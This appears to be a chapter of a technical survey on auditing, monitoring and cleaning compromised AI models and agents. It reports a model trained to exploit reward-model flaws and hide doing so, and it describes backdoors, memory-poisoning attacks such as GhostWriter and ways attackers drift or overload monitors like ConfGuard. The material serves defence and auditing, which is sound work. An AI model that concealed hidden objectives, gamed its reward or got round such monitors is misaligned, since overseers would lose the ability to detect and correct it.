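Auditors start by asking whether a model does anything its owner would not want. In 2025, Anthropic tested auditing with a game in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide that it was doing so. The flaws included a preference for needless decimals and film recommendations.

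Two of the techniques need no access to the weights, only control over the format of the text the model continues. One gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The other has it continue a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.2% of samples from the original model revealed information about the flaws with the first technique, and 11.4% with the second. On the paper's replica, based on the open model Llama 3.3, both rates fell to nearly zero after the replica was trained not to confess.

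They searched the replica's activations on the data used to teach the model to exploit the reward model's flaws, and found a feature that was active where the model did so. They are unsure whether this feature would have helped an auditing team uncover the objective.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that a human team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, and that auditors differ in skill. An agent can start afresh each time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an agent to investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The agent could chat with the model and use one additional tool or set of related tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

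| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and raw text for the model to continue, with a second model generating varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a second model generating varied openings for the answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that gave the agent access to a model's activations helped less than varied prompting. On the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Tools that produced useful evidence on their own sometimes failed to help the agent because it used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise or drew the wrong conclusion.

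These success rates probably overestimate how well real audits would do, because the agent knew there was a planted behaviour to find and had ten guesses. Any guess about a clean model would be wrong, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. Many of the behaviours also appeared in ordinary conversation. An auditor looking for a backdoor with an exact trigger would have to search for that trigger like any other tester, unless the model could be induced to describe it.

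### Rare backdoors and false alarms

Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The detector flags nine of the backdoored models and about 200 of the 9,990 clean ones, so a flagged model has only about a 4% chance of being backdoored. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag the same nine backdoored models and about ten clean ones.

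The work caused by 200 false alarms depends on the method. A classifier gives only a score, so someone has to investigate each flagged model further. Trigger reconstruction gives a candidate trigger that the owner can try on a few prompts. But some harmless phrases also change a clean model's behaviour greatly. In Microsoft's tests, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made one clean model's answers so alike that it came close to the threshold.

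If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would reduce the 200 false alarms to about four and keep eight of the nine true ones. The errors may not be independent, because a natural trojan could set off both detectors.

Microsoft's result of no false alarms among 13 clean models is compatible with either rate in the example. A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would produce no alarms on 13 clean models 77% of the time, and even one with a 20% rate would produce none in about one of every 18 such tests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the developers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without an alarm.

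Those models would also have to resemble the ones that owners want to scan, because a difference in training details can make a detector less accurate, as it did in TrojAI.

### What a clean scan is worth

In the repository example, the detector passes about 9,800 models, one of which is backdoored. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800. In general,

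odds after a clean scan = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

An owner who has reason to distrust a supplier might start by assuming a 10% chance of a backdoor. A clean scan with the same detector would reduce this to about 1%. But that figure assumes the detection rate measured on the kinds of backdoor used to test the detector. If the supplier used a kind that the detector catches only 10% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 9%. The owner usually doesn't know which rate applies, and a capable attacker will prefer the kind that scanners miss.

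A clean scan is thus good evidence against backdoors whose detection rate has been measured on similar models, but weak evidence against others. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports on a scanner that gave no clean verdicts on the 22 models used in its development. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored, and the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. These verdicts avoid false reassurance, but they do not help an owner choose among the 18 suspicious models.

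The result also applies only to the weights the owner scanned. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft's scanner does not inspect an agent's external memory or the software around the model. A support agent's model could pass the scan, and the agent could still load an attacker's instructions from its notes in the next session.

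## What would monitoring of a running system have to record?

The owner has to monitor the running system to detect an attacker who gains control after the initial inspection, whether through new training data, updated weights, edited settings or stored memories. Ordinary logs may not be enough, because developers often design them for diagnosing crashes and slow responses.

The attacks described so far suggest four requirements for monitoring:

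- **A trusted reference for normal behaviour.** Without one, an attacker who steers a learner slowly can make the altered behaviour look normal.
- **Provenance for every stored change.** The owner needs to know where each training example, memory entry, setting and model file came from, and who or what changed it.
- **A link between each stored item and later actions.** An attacker's note may sit unused for weeks before an agent acts on it.
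- **A monitor that the attacker cannot alter.** Someone who controls an agent may be able to make it delete or falsify its own log.

### Which record would reveal which attack?

| Attacker's position | Record that could reveal the attack | What the owner loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The source and arrival time of each item, and the training runs that used it | The ability to find other items from the same source and the models they affected |
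| Rewards | Each reward as its source produced it and as the learner received it | Direct proof of tampering, which leaves only statistical tests |
| Model updates | Each participant's update in every round | The ability to trace a change in the shared model to a participant |
| Weights | A fingerprint of the inspected file, regular fingerprints of the weights in memory, and the model's full inputs and outputs | Assurance that the running model is the inspected one, and examples from which to recover a trigger |
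| Code and configuration | Every change and its author, including changes to what runs at start-up | The ability to explain behaviour that neither the model nor its memory accounts for |
| Content read at run time | The content, its source, any memory the agent made from it, and the sessions that loaded that memory | The connection between a harmful action and the page or email behind it |

A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. It would expose an attacker who overwrites weights in memory, but not a supplier's backdoor, because the backdoor was already there when the owner took the first fingerprint.

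Provenance records can sometimes replace a slow statistical test. In the bandit attack by Jun and colleagues, the attacker changes rewards on their way from the program that collects them to the learner. If the collecting program keeps its own record out of the attacker's reach, the owner can detect even a tiny change by comparing that record with the rewards the learner received. But if an attacker produces false clicks, the two records match, and the owner has to look for patterns in the clicks themselves, as the homogeneity test does with rewards.

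### How long can a small shift go unnoticed?

In the running estimate of network traffic, clean observations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker adds 0.2 to each. The average of n observations has a standard deviation of 1/√n. A monitor that raises an alarm when this average exceeds 3.09/√n has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Under attack the average centres on 0.2, so the chance of an alarm reaches one half when

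0.2 = 3.09/√n, or n = (3.09/0.2)² ≈ 239.

After 239 observations the estimate has moved 1 − 0.99²³⁹, or about 91%, of the way to the attacker's value. The table repeats the calculation for other constant shifts.

| Amount added to each observation | Observations for an even chance of an alarm | Average estimate by then | Share of the intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 0.16 | 32% |
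| 0.2 | 239 | 0.18 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 955 | 0.10 | Over 99.9% |

Halving the shift quadruples the time needed to detect it. Collecting 955 observations takes 16 minutes if the service makes one a second, but more than two and a half years if it makes one a day.

The monitor limits how far an attacker can move the estimate. On average, the estimate moves by no more than about 0.2 before the chance of an alarm reaches one half, whatever constant amount the attacker adds. An attacker who needs a value of 0.5 would probably set off the alarm before reaching it. One who needs only 0.1 can hold the estimate within 10% of that value for more than 700 observations before an alarm becomes likely. Slow attacks therefore suit attackers who benefit from a small distortion over a long time.

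These figures are optimistic because they assume the monitor starts averaging exactly when the attack begins. If the average also includes 1,000 earlier clean observations, the monitor needs about 620 attacked observations, instead of 239, for an even chance of raising an alarm. A shorter window avoids this dilution but is worse at detecting small shifts. Repeating the test also raises the chance of a false alarm.

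The monitor must also store the proper mean, 0, as a fixed reference. If it instead compares new observations with the learner's current estimate, the difference averages only 0.02 after 230 attacked observations and is still shrinking, because the estimate has moved toward those observations. But legitimate traffic also changes, so someone has to decide when to update the reference.

### A monitor outside the attacker's reach

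In security engineering, a reference monitor is a component that checks every action before it takes effect. *Kairos* (2026), a design for controlling agents, gives the standard requirements that the monitor be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough for people to validate. In this design, everything the agent does to the outside world passes through a few channels, such as files and the network, and the monitor can stop an action before it becomes irreversible. The design allows for an entirely hostile agent but assumes that the agent has no other channel to the outside.

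*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies the idea to industrial maintenance. A model estimates from sensor readings how many cycles of use an engine has left, and an agent uses the estimate and retrieved manuals to order maintenance. The attacker can plant text in the manuals or slightly alter the readings, but cannot change the monitor's code or thresholds, which the owner keeps in a separate control system.

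ConfGuard makes two checks. Before the agent acts, the monitor compares the new estimate of an engine's remaining life with recent estimates it accepted for the same engine. Remaining life should not rise, and should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If the estimate departs too far from this pattern, a human decides what to do. After the agent chooses an action, a fixed rule determines from the same estimate whether the engine needs maintenance now, an inspection or nothing. If the agent's order disagrees, ConfGuard rejects it and lets the agent try once more.

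The main tests used simulated data from 100 aircraft engines, divided into 10,196 overlapping windows of sensor readings. When the system checked that the estimate lay within a fixed range, a covert attacker with one attempt could cause unnecessary urgent maintenance in 52.9% of windows from healthy engines. Comparing with each engine's history reduced this to 4.6% and sent 2.7% of clean windows to a human.

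The monitor did much worse against an attacker who altered successive windows while staying just inside the limits. It added each accepted estimate to the history it used to judge the next, so the attacker could gradually shift what counted as normal. This attacker succeeded in 63.8% of healthy windows, and the monitor caught none of the attacks before the first harmful order. Moving a healthy engine's estimate far enough could take as few as four windows. Arunkumar and colleagues gave this attacker more precise control over the estimate than a real one would probably have, so the figure is an upper bound. Still, protecting the monitor's code is not enough if the attacker can write its reference data.

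Updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles lowered the attacker's success to 48.0%. With an inspection every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, slightly higher than with the rolling history, because the old reference no longer described the engine well. A trusted reference must therefore be renewed regularly from a source the attacker can't influence, and the owner has to pay for the inspections.

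Making the monitor more sensitive was an expensive substitute. In a version with a shorter history, raising the permitted rate of false escalations from 5% to 20% reduced the persistent attacker's success rate only from 86.8% to 77.5%. The extra cost per decision rose from $1.33 to $7.44, assuming each escalation costs $45.

The two checks also cover different attacks. The fixed rule stopped all 300 attempts to change an order's urgency through text in the manuals, though Arunkumar and colleagues point out that this follows from how they built the rule. Used alone, the rule raised the sensor attack's success rate from 54% to 88%, because it forced the agent to follow corrupted estimates that the agent would sometimes have treated cautiously. Neither check did much to stop planted text that changed a part number or a technician. A separate provenance check stopped those attacks but had no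 effect on the sensor attack.

### When the attacker wants the alarm to sound

An attacker who cannot get a wrong decision past ConfGuard may try to trigger it instead. When readings were altered to do this, 96.1% of decisions went to a human. The agent ordered nothing wrong but did almost none of its work. Such an attack disrupts the system rather than controlling it, and the owner will soon notice.

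The $45 represents half an hour of a maintenance planner's time. If a company makes 1,000 such decisions a day, the clean rate of 2.7% produces 27 alerts and 13.5 hours of work. At 96.1%, there are 961 alerts and about 480 hours of work, enough for 60 full-time planners. A team that cannot keep up must delay decisions or approve them without proper checks. Hasty approval could allow a disruptive attack to become a means of control, because planners might miss a wrong order among so many alerts.

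Arunkumar and colleagues suggest watching for an unusual rate of escalations across all machines and limiting the number from any one machine, but they tested neither. A limit requires a rule for what happens once a machine reaches it. If the agent then proceeds without review, the attacker can switch off the monitor by overloading it. If the agent stops, the attacker can halt its work. An attacker who only doubled the usual number of alerts would be harder to notice and would still take up another 13.5 hours of the company's time a day.

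Alert volume is a problem even when nobody is trying to increase it. An owner who monitors 1,000 quantities, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per test, should expect about one false alarm per round of tests. When attacks are rare, most alerts will be false, as with scans of a model repository. Provenance can reduce the work per alert, because an investigator who knows the source of a change can often explain it quickly.

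### Attacks that wait in memory

An attack on an agent's memory may have no unusual effect that a monitor could measure until long after the agent has saved the attacker's text. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by one of the study's researchers, describes a study in IEEE Access of 2,614 simulated attack sequences on agents with memory. The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checks of individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggering until their effects appeared in later interactions.

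The article gives no detection rates for the four types, so we can't tell how often single-step checks failed. Because the attacks were simulated, they also don't show how common real ones are. Single-step checks failed because each step can look normal on its own. When the agent saves a note that requests from a certain person already have approval, the text may look like a routine fact. When the agent later approves a request from that person, it appears to be following its notes correctly. An investigator needs to see both events to recognise the attack.

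Tests of an agent should therefore continue after the suspicious text has entered memory. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, warns that a test that stops there will miss delayed effects. It also describes a demonstration by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which injected text changed the session summaries of an agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service. The summaries carried the attacker's instructions into later sessions.

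### Checking what an agent saves and loads

Torres and colleagues examined how well such checks work on office assistants that handle email and calendars. In their attack, GhostWriter, an outsider sends a message that the assistant will store. The message might falsely announce a colleague's new email address. When the user later asks the assistant to email that colleague, it emails the attacker instead. The attacker needs no access to the assistant, its memory or the user's account.

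The tests covered 16 scenarios, each run five times, on five memory systems with four language models. Each assistant began with memories of a simulated working week. On average, the assistants saved the planted content in about 98% of attempts, and it altered their later behaviour in about 60%. One system, which treats memories as examples of past work instead of established facts, was generally less susceptible, with rates between 28% and 63%.

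A model trained to detect prompt injections caught none of these messages. A general chat model asked to look for injections caught 85% of those with direct commands, but only 6% of those with false facts or polite requests. A false email address contains no command, so the assistant needs to consider who supplied it and whether it conflicts with an address already on record.

Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, uses a language model to judge each memory before the assistant saves it, and can screen memories again before the assistant uses them. It offers three policies for saving. The middle one calculates a vulnerability score,

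V = t × (1 − o),

and rejects a memory if V is 0.6 or more. Here t is higher for instructions than for facts, and o is higher for trusted sources. An instruction from an untrusted email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, so V is 0.8 and the policy rejects it. A changed address from the same email counts as contact information, with t = 0.1, so V is only 0.08. The policy also rejects memories that seem useless or unreliable, but a useful-looking address can pass that test. In the experiments with OpenAI's and Google's models, this policy still let the assistants save at least 70% of the planted content. Recording the source therefore helps only if the decision gives it enough weight.

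The strictest policy uses seven questions, including whether the memory could change the assistant's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A second judge looks for signs that the message has manipulated the first. This reduced the share of planted content saved to an average of 15% with three of the language models, but the fourth, a small Llama model, still saved 77%. Adding the second screen brought overall attack success below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama, compared with about 60% without a defence.

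Usefulness fell only slightly in these tests. For the memory system that Torres and colleagues discuss in most detail, a 0-to-1 measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones usually fell by 0.01 to 0.04, where it fell at all. The assistants chose the right tool about as often as before. The Llama model lost more usefulness because it also rejected legitimate memories.

AM-Sentry's results are promising, but the attackers did not know about the defence or try to get around it. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in its formulas by intuition and tested usefulness only on their own simulated week. A dishonest employee would be a harder case, since the defence gives internal contacts a high trust score.

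Screening each entry separately can also miss harmful combinations. *MemPoison* found that checks at the time of saving admit records that look harmless but cause harm when the agent retrieves them together or when a trigger appears. For example, one entry might name a supplier's new contact, and another might state that this contact can approve payments. The screen before use is more likely to catch such a combination, provided it considers the entries together.

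Defences that work in one setting may do nothing in another. Leong (2026), in *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, tested six defences against delayed attacks in 5,040 runs on nine open models. Four of the defences barely changed how often the attacks succeeded.

IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a similar check proposed by the security company Forcepoint. It gives each memory a risk score based on several signals, then rejects or quarantines risky memories, marks them as untrusted or asks the user to confirm them. Forcepoint has demonstrated the attack on a travel assistant, but the article reports no test of the scoring scheme. AM-Sentry is the nearest tested equivalent, but its results varied so much with the policy and the judging model that they are weak evidence of how well another scoring scheme would work.

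### From a memory to an action

Some attacks will pass every screen, so an owner also needs a way to trace them afterwards. Suppose the support agent described earlier sends a password to an unknown server. An investigator would start with the outgoing message, identify the session that sent it, and list the memory entries loaded in that session. If one entry came from an outside web page, the investigator could find every other entry from that page and every session that loaded any of them.

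Monitoring an agent's memory requires recording each entry's identifier, source and earlier versions, and which entries were loaded in each session. If the agent condenses three documents into one summary, the summary's record should name all three. Lin and Hao (2026) argue in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that an owner must record provenance and versions from the moment of storage, rather than adding this protection only when the agent retrieves memories or acts on them.

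The order of events can also warn of an attack. Leong (2026) found in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* that successful attacks on one kind of agent had to call a memory-recall tool before the tool that sends email. This finding applies where the agent looks up the destination through visible tool calls. An agent that loads its memory automatically at the start of a session, as HERMES does, makes no such call, so the software that loads the memory has to record the loading.

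A log of loaded entries does not prove which one caused an action. If the agent loaded 50 entries, the investigator could test a suspected entry by repeating the session many times with and without it. The repetitions need a closed test environment, so that the agent doesn't send the password again, and saved copies of the model, the instructions and the tool outputs from the original session.

### Changes made before the agent starts

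A published list of attack techniques can help an owner check for gaps in these records. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) identifies two ways for an attack to persist through an agent's skills. A malicious skill may write to the instruction files that the agent reads at start-up, or change the agent's configuration. Either change can outlast the skill. The agent cannot tell whether a person or a skill wrote a line in an instruction file, so the provenance record has to come from outside the agent.

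A monitor that records only the agent's actions can miss configuration attacks. In one published vulnerability, a malicious project could run commands as the agent started, before the agent had asked the user whether to trust the project. In another, a project setting sent all the agent's traffic with its model provider, including login tokens, to a server the attacker chose. In the second case, the agent's recorded actions could look entirely normal, so the owner would need a record of the changed setting or of the server that received the traffic to detect the attack.

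Recording has to begin before the agent starts and include the files that determine what runs at start-up, because attackers have already used start-up settings to run malicious code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a May 2026 incident, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, in which attackers compromised about 323 packages in npm, a widely used collection of JavaScript software. The malicious code changed the settings of a coding agent and a code editor so that a credential-stealing program ran again whenever the agent started or the user opened the project. It also searched the computer for other projects to infect.

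### What the logs themselves expose

These logs contain much of the information that an attacker might want. A full log of a medical agent includes patients' questions, the records the agent consulted and its answers. Anyone who obtains the log can get this information without attacking the agent, so the owner has to restrict access to the log and keep it separate from the system it describes.

Storing fingerprints instead of text would reduce the exposure. An investigator could still check whether an entry changed or whether two entries are identical, but could not read the entries or search for similar wording. Recovering the secret in the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues requires two complete inputs, so it would not be possible from fingerprints alone.

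The owner also has to choose how long to keep logs. If the owner deletes them after 30 days and an attacker's note stays inactive in the agent's memory for 60, the record of where the note came from will be gone by the time it takes effect. The owner could keep the sources, times and links for as long as the memory entry exists, and delete the full text of sessions earlier. An investigator could then trace an old attack to its source, but might not know exactly what the agent read there.

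In federated learning, privacy protections can prevent the owner from keeping the most useful records. The server never receives the participants' data, and some systems also use secure aggregation, in which participants encrypt their updates so that the server can recover only the sum. The server then cannot compare participants or exclude a suspicious update.

An attack may be hard to trace even if the server has every update. The server could check whether the model improves less when a particular participant takes part. But in the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, each participant took part only about 12 times during the attack. Each round also had an average of five malicious participants, so the absence of any one would make little difference.

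A better reference might be a second model, trained only by a small group of participants the owner has reason to trust. This model should normally be less accurate than the shared model because it learns from less data. If it is more accurate, the owner has good reason to investigate, even without knowing which participants are responsible.

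## Can an owner remove the attacker's control and know that it is gone?

An owner who has traced an attack to its source has to stop the harmful behaviour, remove whatever stores it and close the route the attacker used. Suppose the support agent has been sending tickets to an unknown server. Blocking the server's address stops the leak, but the attacker's note stays in the agent's memory. If the note sends the agent back to the attacker's page, the attacker can list a new server address there. If the owner deletes the note but leaves the page reachable, the agent may read the page when a similar fault occurs and save the same instructions.

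The same thing can happen with weights. A company whose mail filter learned a backdoor from poisoned mail can restore last month's weights, which removes the backdoor. If the poisoned messages are still in the training set, next week's retraining will put it back.

### Removing a backdoor from weights

| Method | What it does to a backdoor | Main cost | How the backdoor can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
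| Clean fine-tuning (further training on trusted examples) | Changes weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary tasks | Some trusted data and a short training run | The examples hardly change the weights it uses |
| Pruning (setting some weights or neurons to zero) | Deletes it if it lies in the part removed | Some loss of ability, which fine-tuning may repair | It lies in the part the owner keeps |
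| Distillation (training a new model to imitate the old one's outputs) | Leaves the old weights behind | Many outputs from the old model and a training run for the new one | The trigger occurs in the inputs used |
| Retraining from trusted data | Leaves both the old weights and the old outputs behind | The whole of the original training | Some of the poison is still in the data |

The compute needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it processes. The largest model in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion weights and trained on about 260 billion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take about 1/26,000 as much compute as pretraining, so most owners will try fine-tuning first.

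Fine-tuning reduced one coding agent's backdoor to a 2% success rate but left other backdoors almost intact. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested it on a retriever, the model that picks documents for a search agent. The owner trained the retriever on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 passes, in some runs after pruning the 30% of weights closest to zero. The trigger still lowered answer scores by 28.6 to 30.1 points out of 100 on one set of questions and by 23.1 to 24.1 points on another. The drop varied so little between settings that more passes through the same data would probably not have eliminated it.

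Pruning by size can fail on the toy mail filter because it removes the smallest weights first, and the attacker made the backdoor's weight w large. Pruning neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs would work better against the one-neuron attack, but it would miss a backdoor spread over neurons that the model also needs for ordinary inputs.

Other methods try to remove only the part of the model's computation that the attacker uses. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) does this by projection, which removes a vector's component along a chosen direction. For a vector a and a direction v of length 1, the result is

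a − (v · a)v.

When the trigger was present, a backdoored model captioned a picture of a motorcycle with the attacker's taunt. After the treatment, it gave a normal caption, but this single example does not show how often the treatment works. The treatment would probably also harm a classifier backdoored in the way Eggen and colleagues describe, because that attack uses directions the classifier needs to tell its classes apart.

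Researchers often report how well a model still works after treatment or how long the treatment takes, which are easier to measure than whether the backdoor is gone. *TMT* (2026) gives preliminary results for robot controllers, which still completed 92% to 95% of tasks on ordinary inputs after treatment. *Patronus* (2025) treats BERT, a small language model, in three passes of about five and a half minutes each and calls the elimination permanent. The treatment's loss fell almost to zero, but this shows only that the training met its own objective. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another, so success against one backdoor is weak evidence that a treatment will work against others.

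### Starting again with a new model

Few recent studies seem to have measured how well distillation into a new model, or full retraining, removes a backdoor. The case for both rests mainly on reasoning. In distillation, the new model starts without the attacker's weights and can learn the backdoor only from outputs of the original model that show it. If the trigger is a rare string, ordinary inputs are unlikely to include it. But if the trigger is a file path containing the owner's company name, the owner's requests will set off the backdoor, and the new model will learn to imitate it.

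*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly assumes that the backdoor is inactive on inputs without the trigger, because its removal method uses the poisoned model as its own teacher on those inputs. In tests of one attack on two models, the attacker's behaviour appeared on 87% to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, it appeared on at most 4% of prompts in every setting but one, where it appeared on 18% of harmful requests. The paper attributes that rate to the model's own willingness to answer such requests. Each rate without the trigger comes from 100 prompts, and even zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also knew which behaviour to look for, and an owner may not.

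Retraining avoids this problem but can reintroduce a backdoor if the data is still poisoned. If the original collection contains 2,500 poisoned documents and a filter removes 90% of them, the remaining 250 would be enough to replant the backdoor that made models write gibberish. Trusted data therefore has to come from sources the attacker could not reach, which is a difficult standard for text from the public web.

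### Correcting a model without looking for a backdoor

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but it may still be possible to remove them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removal without detection to handwashing, which gets rid of germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. The owner can still find x + y reliably without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong. The owner picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the owner repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

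An attacker chooses which inputs to corrupt, so the errors are not random. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore query the model on other inputs that the attacker could not predict. Suppose a model should compute 2x + 1, but the attacker has made it answer 100 at x = 5. The owner queries it at 1 and 3, gets 3 and 7, and extends the straight line through these points to x = 5. This gives 11, the correct answer.

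The owner draws two random points that lie on a line with the input. Each point taken alone is a uniformly random input, so the attacker is unlikely to have corrupted it. The owner extrapolates from the model's outputs at the two points to estimate the output at the original input, then repeats the procedure and takes the median estimate. This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables.

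The method needs a very accurate model because small errors grow when the owner extends the line from the random points to the input in question, which tends to be far from them. To guarantee an answer within δ of the reference value, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For n = 100, the model must be 2,000 times as precise as the answer. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and the owner has some labelled examples, a better version reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^(9/10). For polynomials of degree d, the factor is on the order of (nd²)^d, or about 700 million for n = 100 and d = 3, before constants.

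### Which functions the proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to replace a whole model if the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of n yes-or-no inputs. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether the number of "yes" values among certain inputs is even or odd. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least τ. Decision trees of limited depth are one example.

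A sufficiently accurate model must have noticeable weight on the same parities as the true function, no matter how the attacker built it. The owner finds these parities by querying the model, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. The resulting model has almost the same probability distribution whether or not the original had a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues define security this way, so the owner never has to decide whether the original was clean.

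For trees of depth log n, this is more efficient than the known methods of learning from examples alone. But the suspect model's error rate must be on the order of 1/n², which for 1,000 inputs is about one error in a million, again ignoring constant factors.

The owner can check the model's accuracy on trusted samples. The proofs also depend on an assumption about the world, that the correct answers have the required form, and they fail if it is false. They also require inputs distributed uniformly over a known set.

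Language models are far from meeting these conditions. Nobody has shown that good answers to prompts follow a simple function of this kind, or found a way to calculate the answer to one prompt from the answers to random others. Many prompts also have several good answers, so a majority or median may not exist.

An owner could instead ask the same question in several wordings and compare the answers. This resembles randomised smoothing, which queries a model at points near the input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat smoothing by also corrupting all the nearby points. A backdoor triggered by a subject rather than an exact phrase would survive most rewording. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether the same approach works for broader classes of functions that are common in real data.

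### Rolling back an agent's memory

An agent's owner may be able to remove the attacker's control more easily, because the agent's memory is a set of records that the owner can copy. Rollback restores a copy from before the compromise. If the support agent saved the attacker's note on March 3, the copy from March 2 does not contain it, as long as the attacker could not alter the copies.

The owner has to know that the date was March 3. The first harmful action doesn't reliably indicate that date, since it may come weeks later. Without provenance records, the owner has to guess, and a copy that is one day too recent restores the attacker's note. A much older copy is safer but loses more legitimate notes.

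With good provenance, the owner can delete the note and keep the rest, but must also find everything the agent derived from the note. The agent may have included the note in a monthly summary and later turned the summary into a skill. A text search could miss both, because neither has to contain the original wording or the page's address. If the owner deletes only the note, the agent will still follow the skill.

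To find the derived entries, the owner first lists those that came directly from the attacker's page. They then add every entry written in a session that loaded any listed entry, and repeat this step until there are no more to add. Most of the entries found this way may be harmless. For example, suppose an agent has 3,000 entries, one of them planted, and each session loads 50 at random and writes one new entry. After 200 sessions, about 20 entries on average trace back to the planted one, although few of them may repeat its content.

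If the agent loads all its memory at the start of each session, every entry written since the compromise traces back to the planted one. Deleting only the entries that trace back to it then removes as much work as a rollback would. The owner can recover some of the lost work by rebuilding summaries from their original documents, leaving out the attacker's page.

This reasoning follows from how agents store and load text, and we would need experiments to show how well it works in practice. Rolling back an agent's memory doesn't restore project files, start-up settings or tool descriptions, which may also contain the attacker's instructions.

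### The Durable Task compromises

Durable Task is a set of Microsoft tools for building applications that run long sequences of steps. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026, 17 days apart.

On May 19, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software. Kurmi (2026), in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, describes code that ran when a program loaded the package. The code stole passwords and access keys, and could install a fake database service that restarted with the machine. *durabletask*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, traces the upload to a GitHub account compromised in an earlier attack. The attacker used the account to extract secrets from the project's repository, which held the token for publishing to PyPI.

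Microsoft withdrew the malicious versions within two hours of the first upload. This stopped new installations but did not remove the fake service from machines that already had it, and the stolen keys remained valid until their owners replaced them. Kurmi therefore warns affected users that uninstalling the package is not enough.

On June 5, someone used the same contributor account to add five files to the Azure/durabletask repository on GitHub. One was a program that stole credentials. The other four were configuration files that made Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code start the program when a developer opened the repository. The files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code used automatic start-up features, while the file for Cursor contained an instruction for its agent to run the program. Pires, Zi and colleagues report in *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub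 repositories* that the attacker had backdated the change to March 2020.

Researchers attribute the June attack to Miasma, a self-spreading program related to the Mini Shai-Hulud malware behind the May attack. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on the day of the attack. HaystackID's *When the Worm Targets the Assistant* cautions that the public record does not establish whether those repositories carried this code. Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had restored all 73 after review (*Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, 2026).

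### A failed eviction or a new entry?

Kurmi gives two possible explanations for the second breach. Either Microsoft had not fully replaced the credentials stolen in May, or Miasma captured the contributor's credentials again. Cloudsmith, a software security company quoted by Expert Insights, thinks incomplete replacement is likely. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) says Microsoft seems never to have replaced the stolen credentials. But the published evidence shows that the same account made both changes, which fits either explanation.

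The date GitHub issued the credential used in June would help show whether the attack was a failed eviction or a new entry. If GitHub issued it before May 19 and it was among those stolen, the eviction failed because the credential still worked. A newer credential would point to a second theft. That could still be a failed eviction if the credential was stolen by malware left on the contributor's machine since May. It would be a new entry if the machine had been clean and the contributor later opened another infected project.

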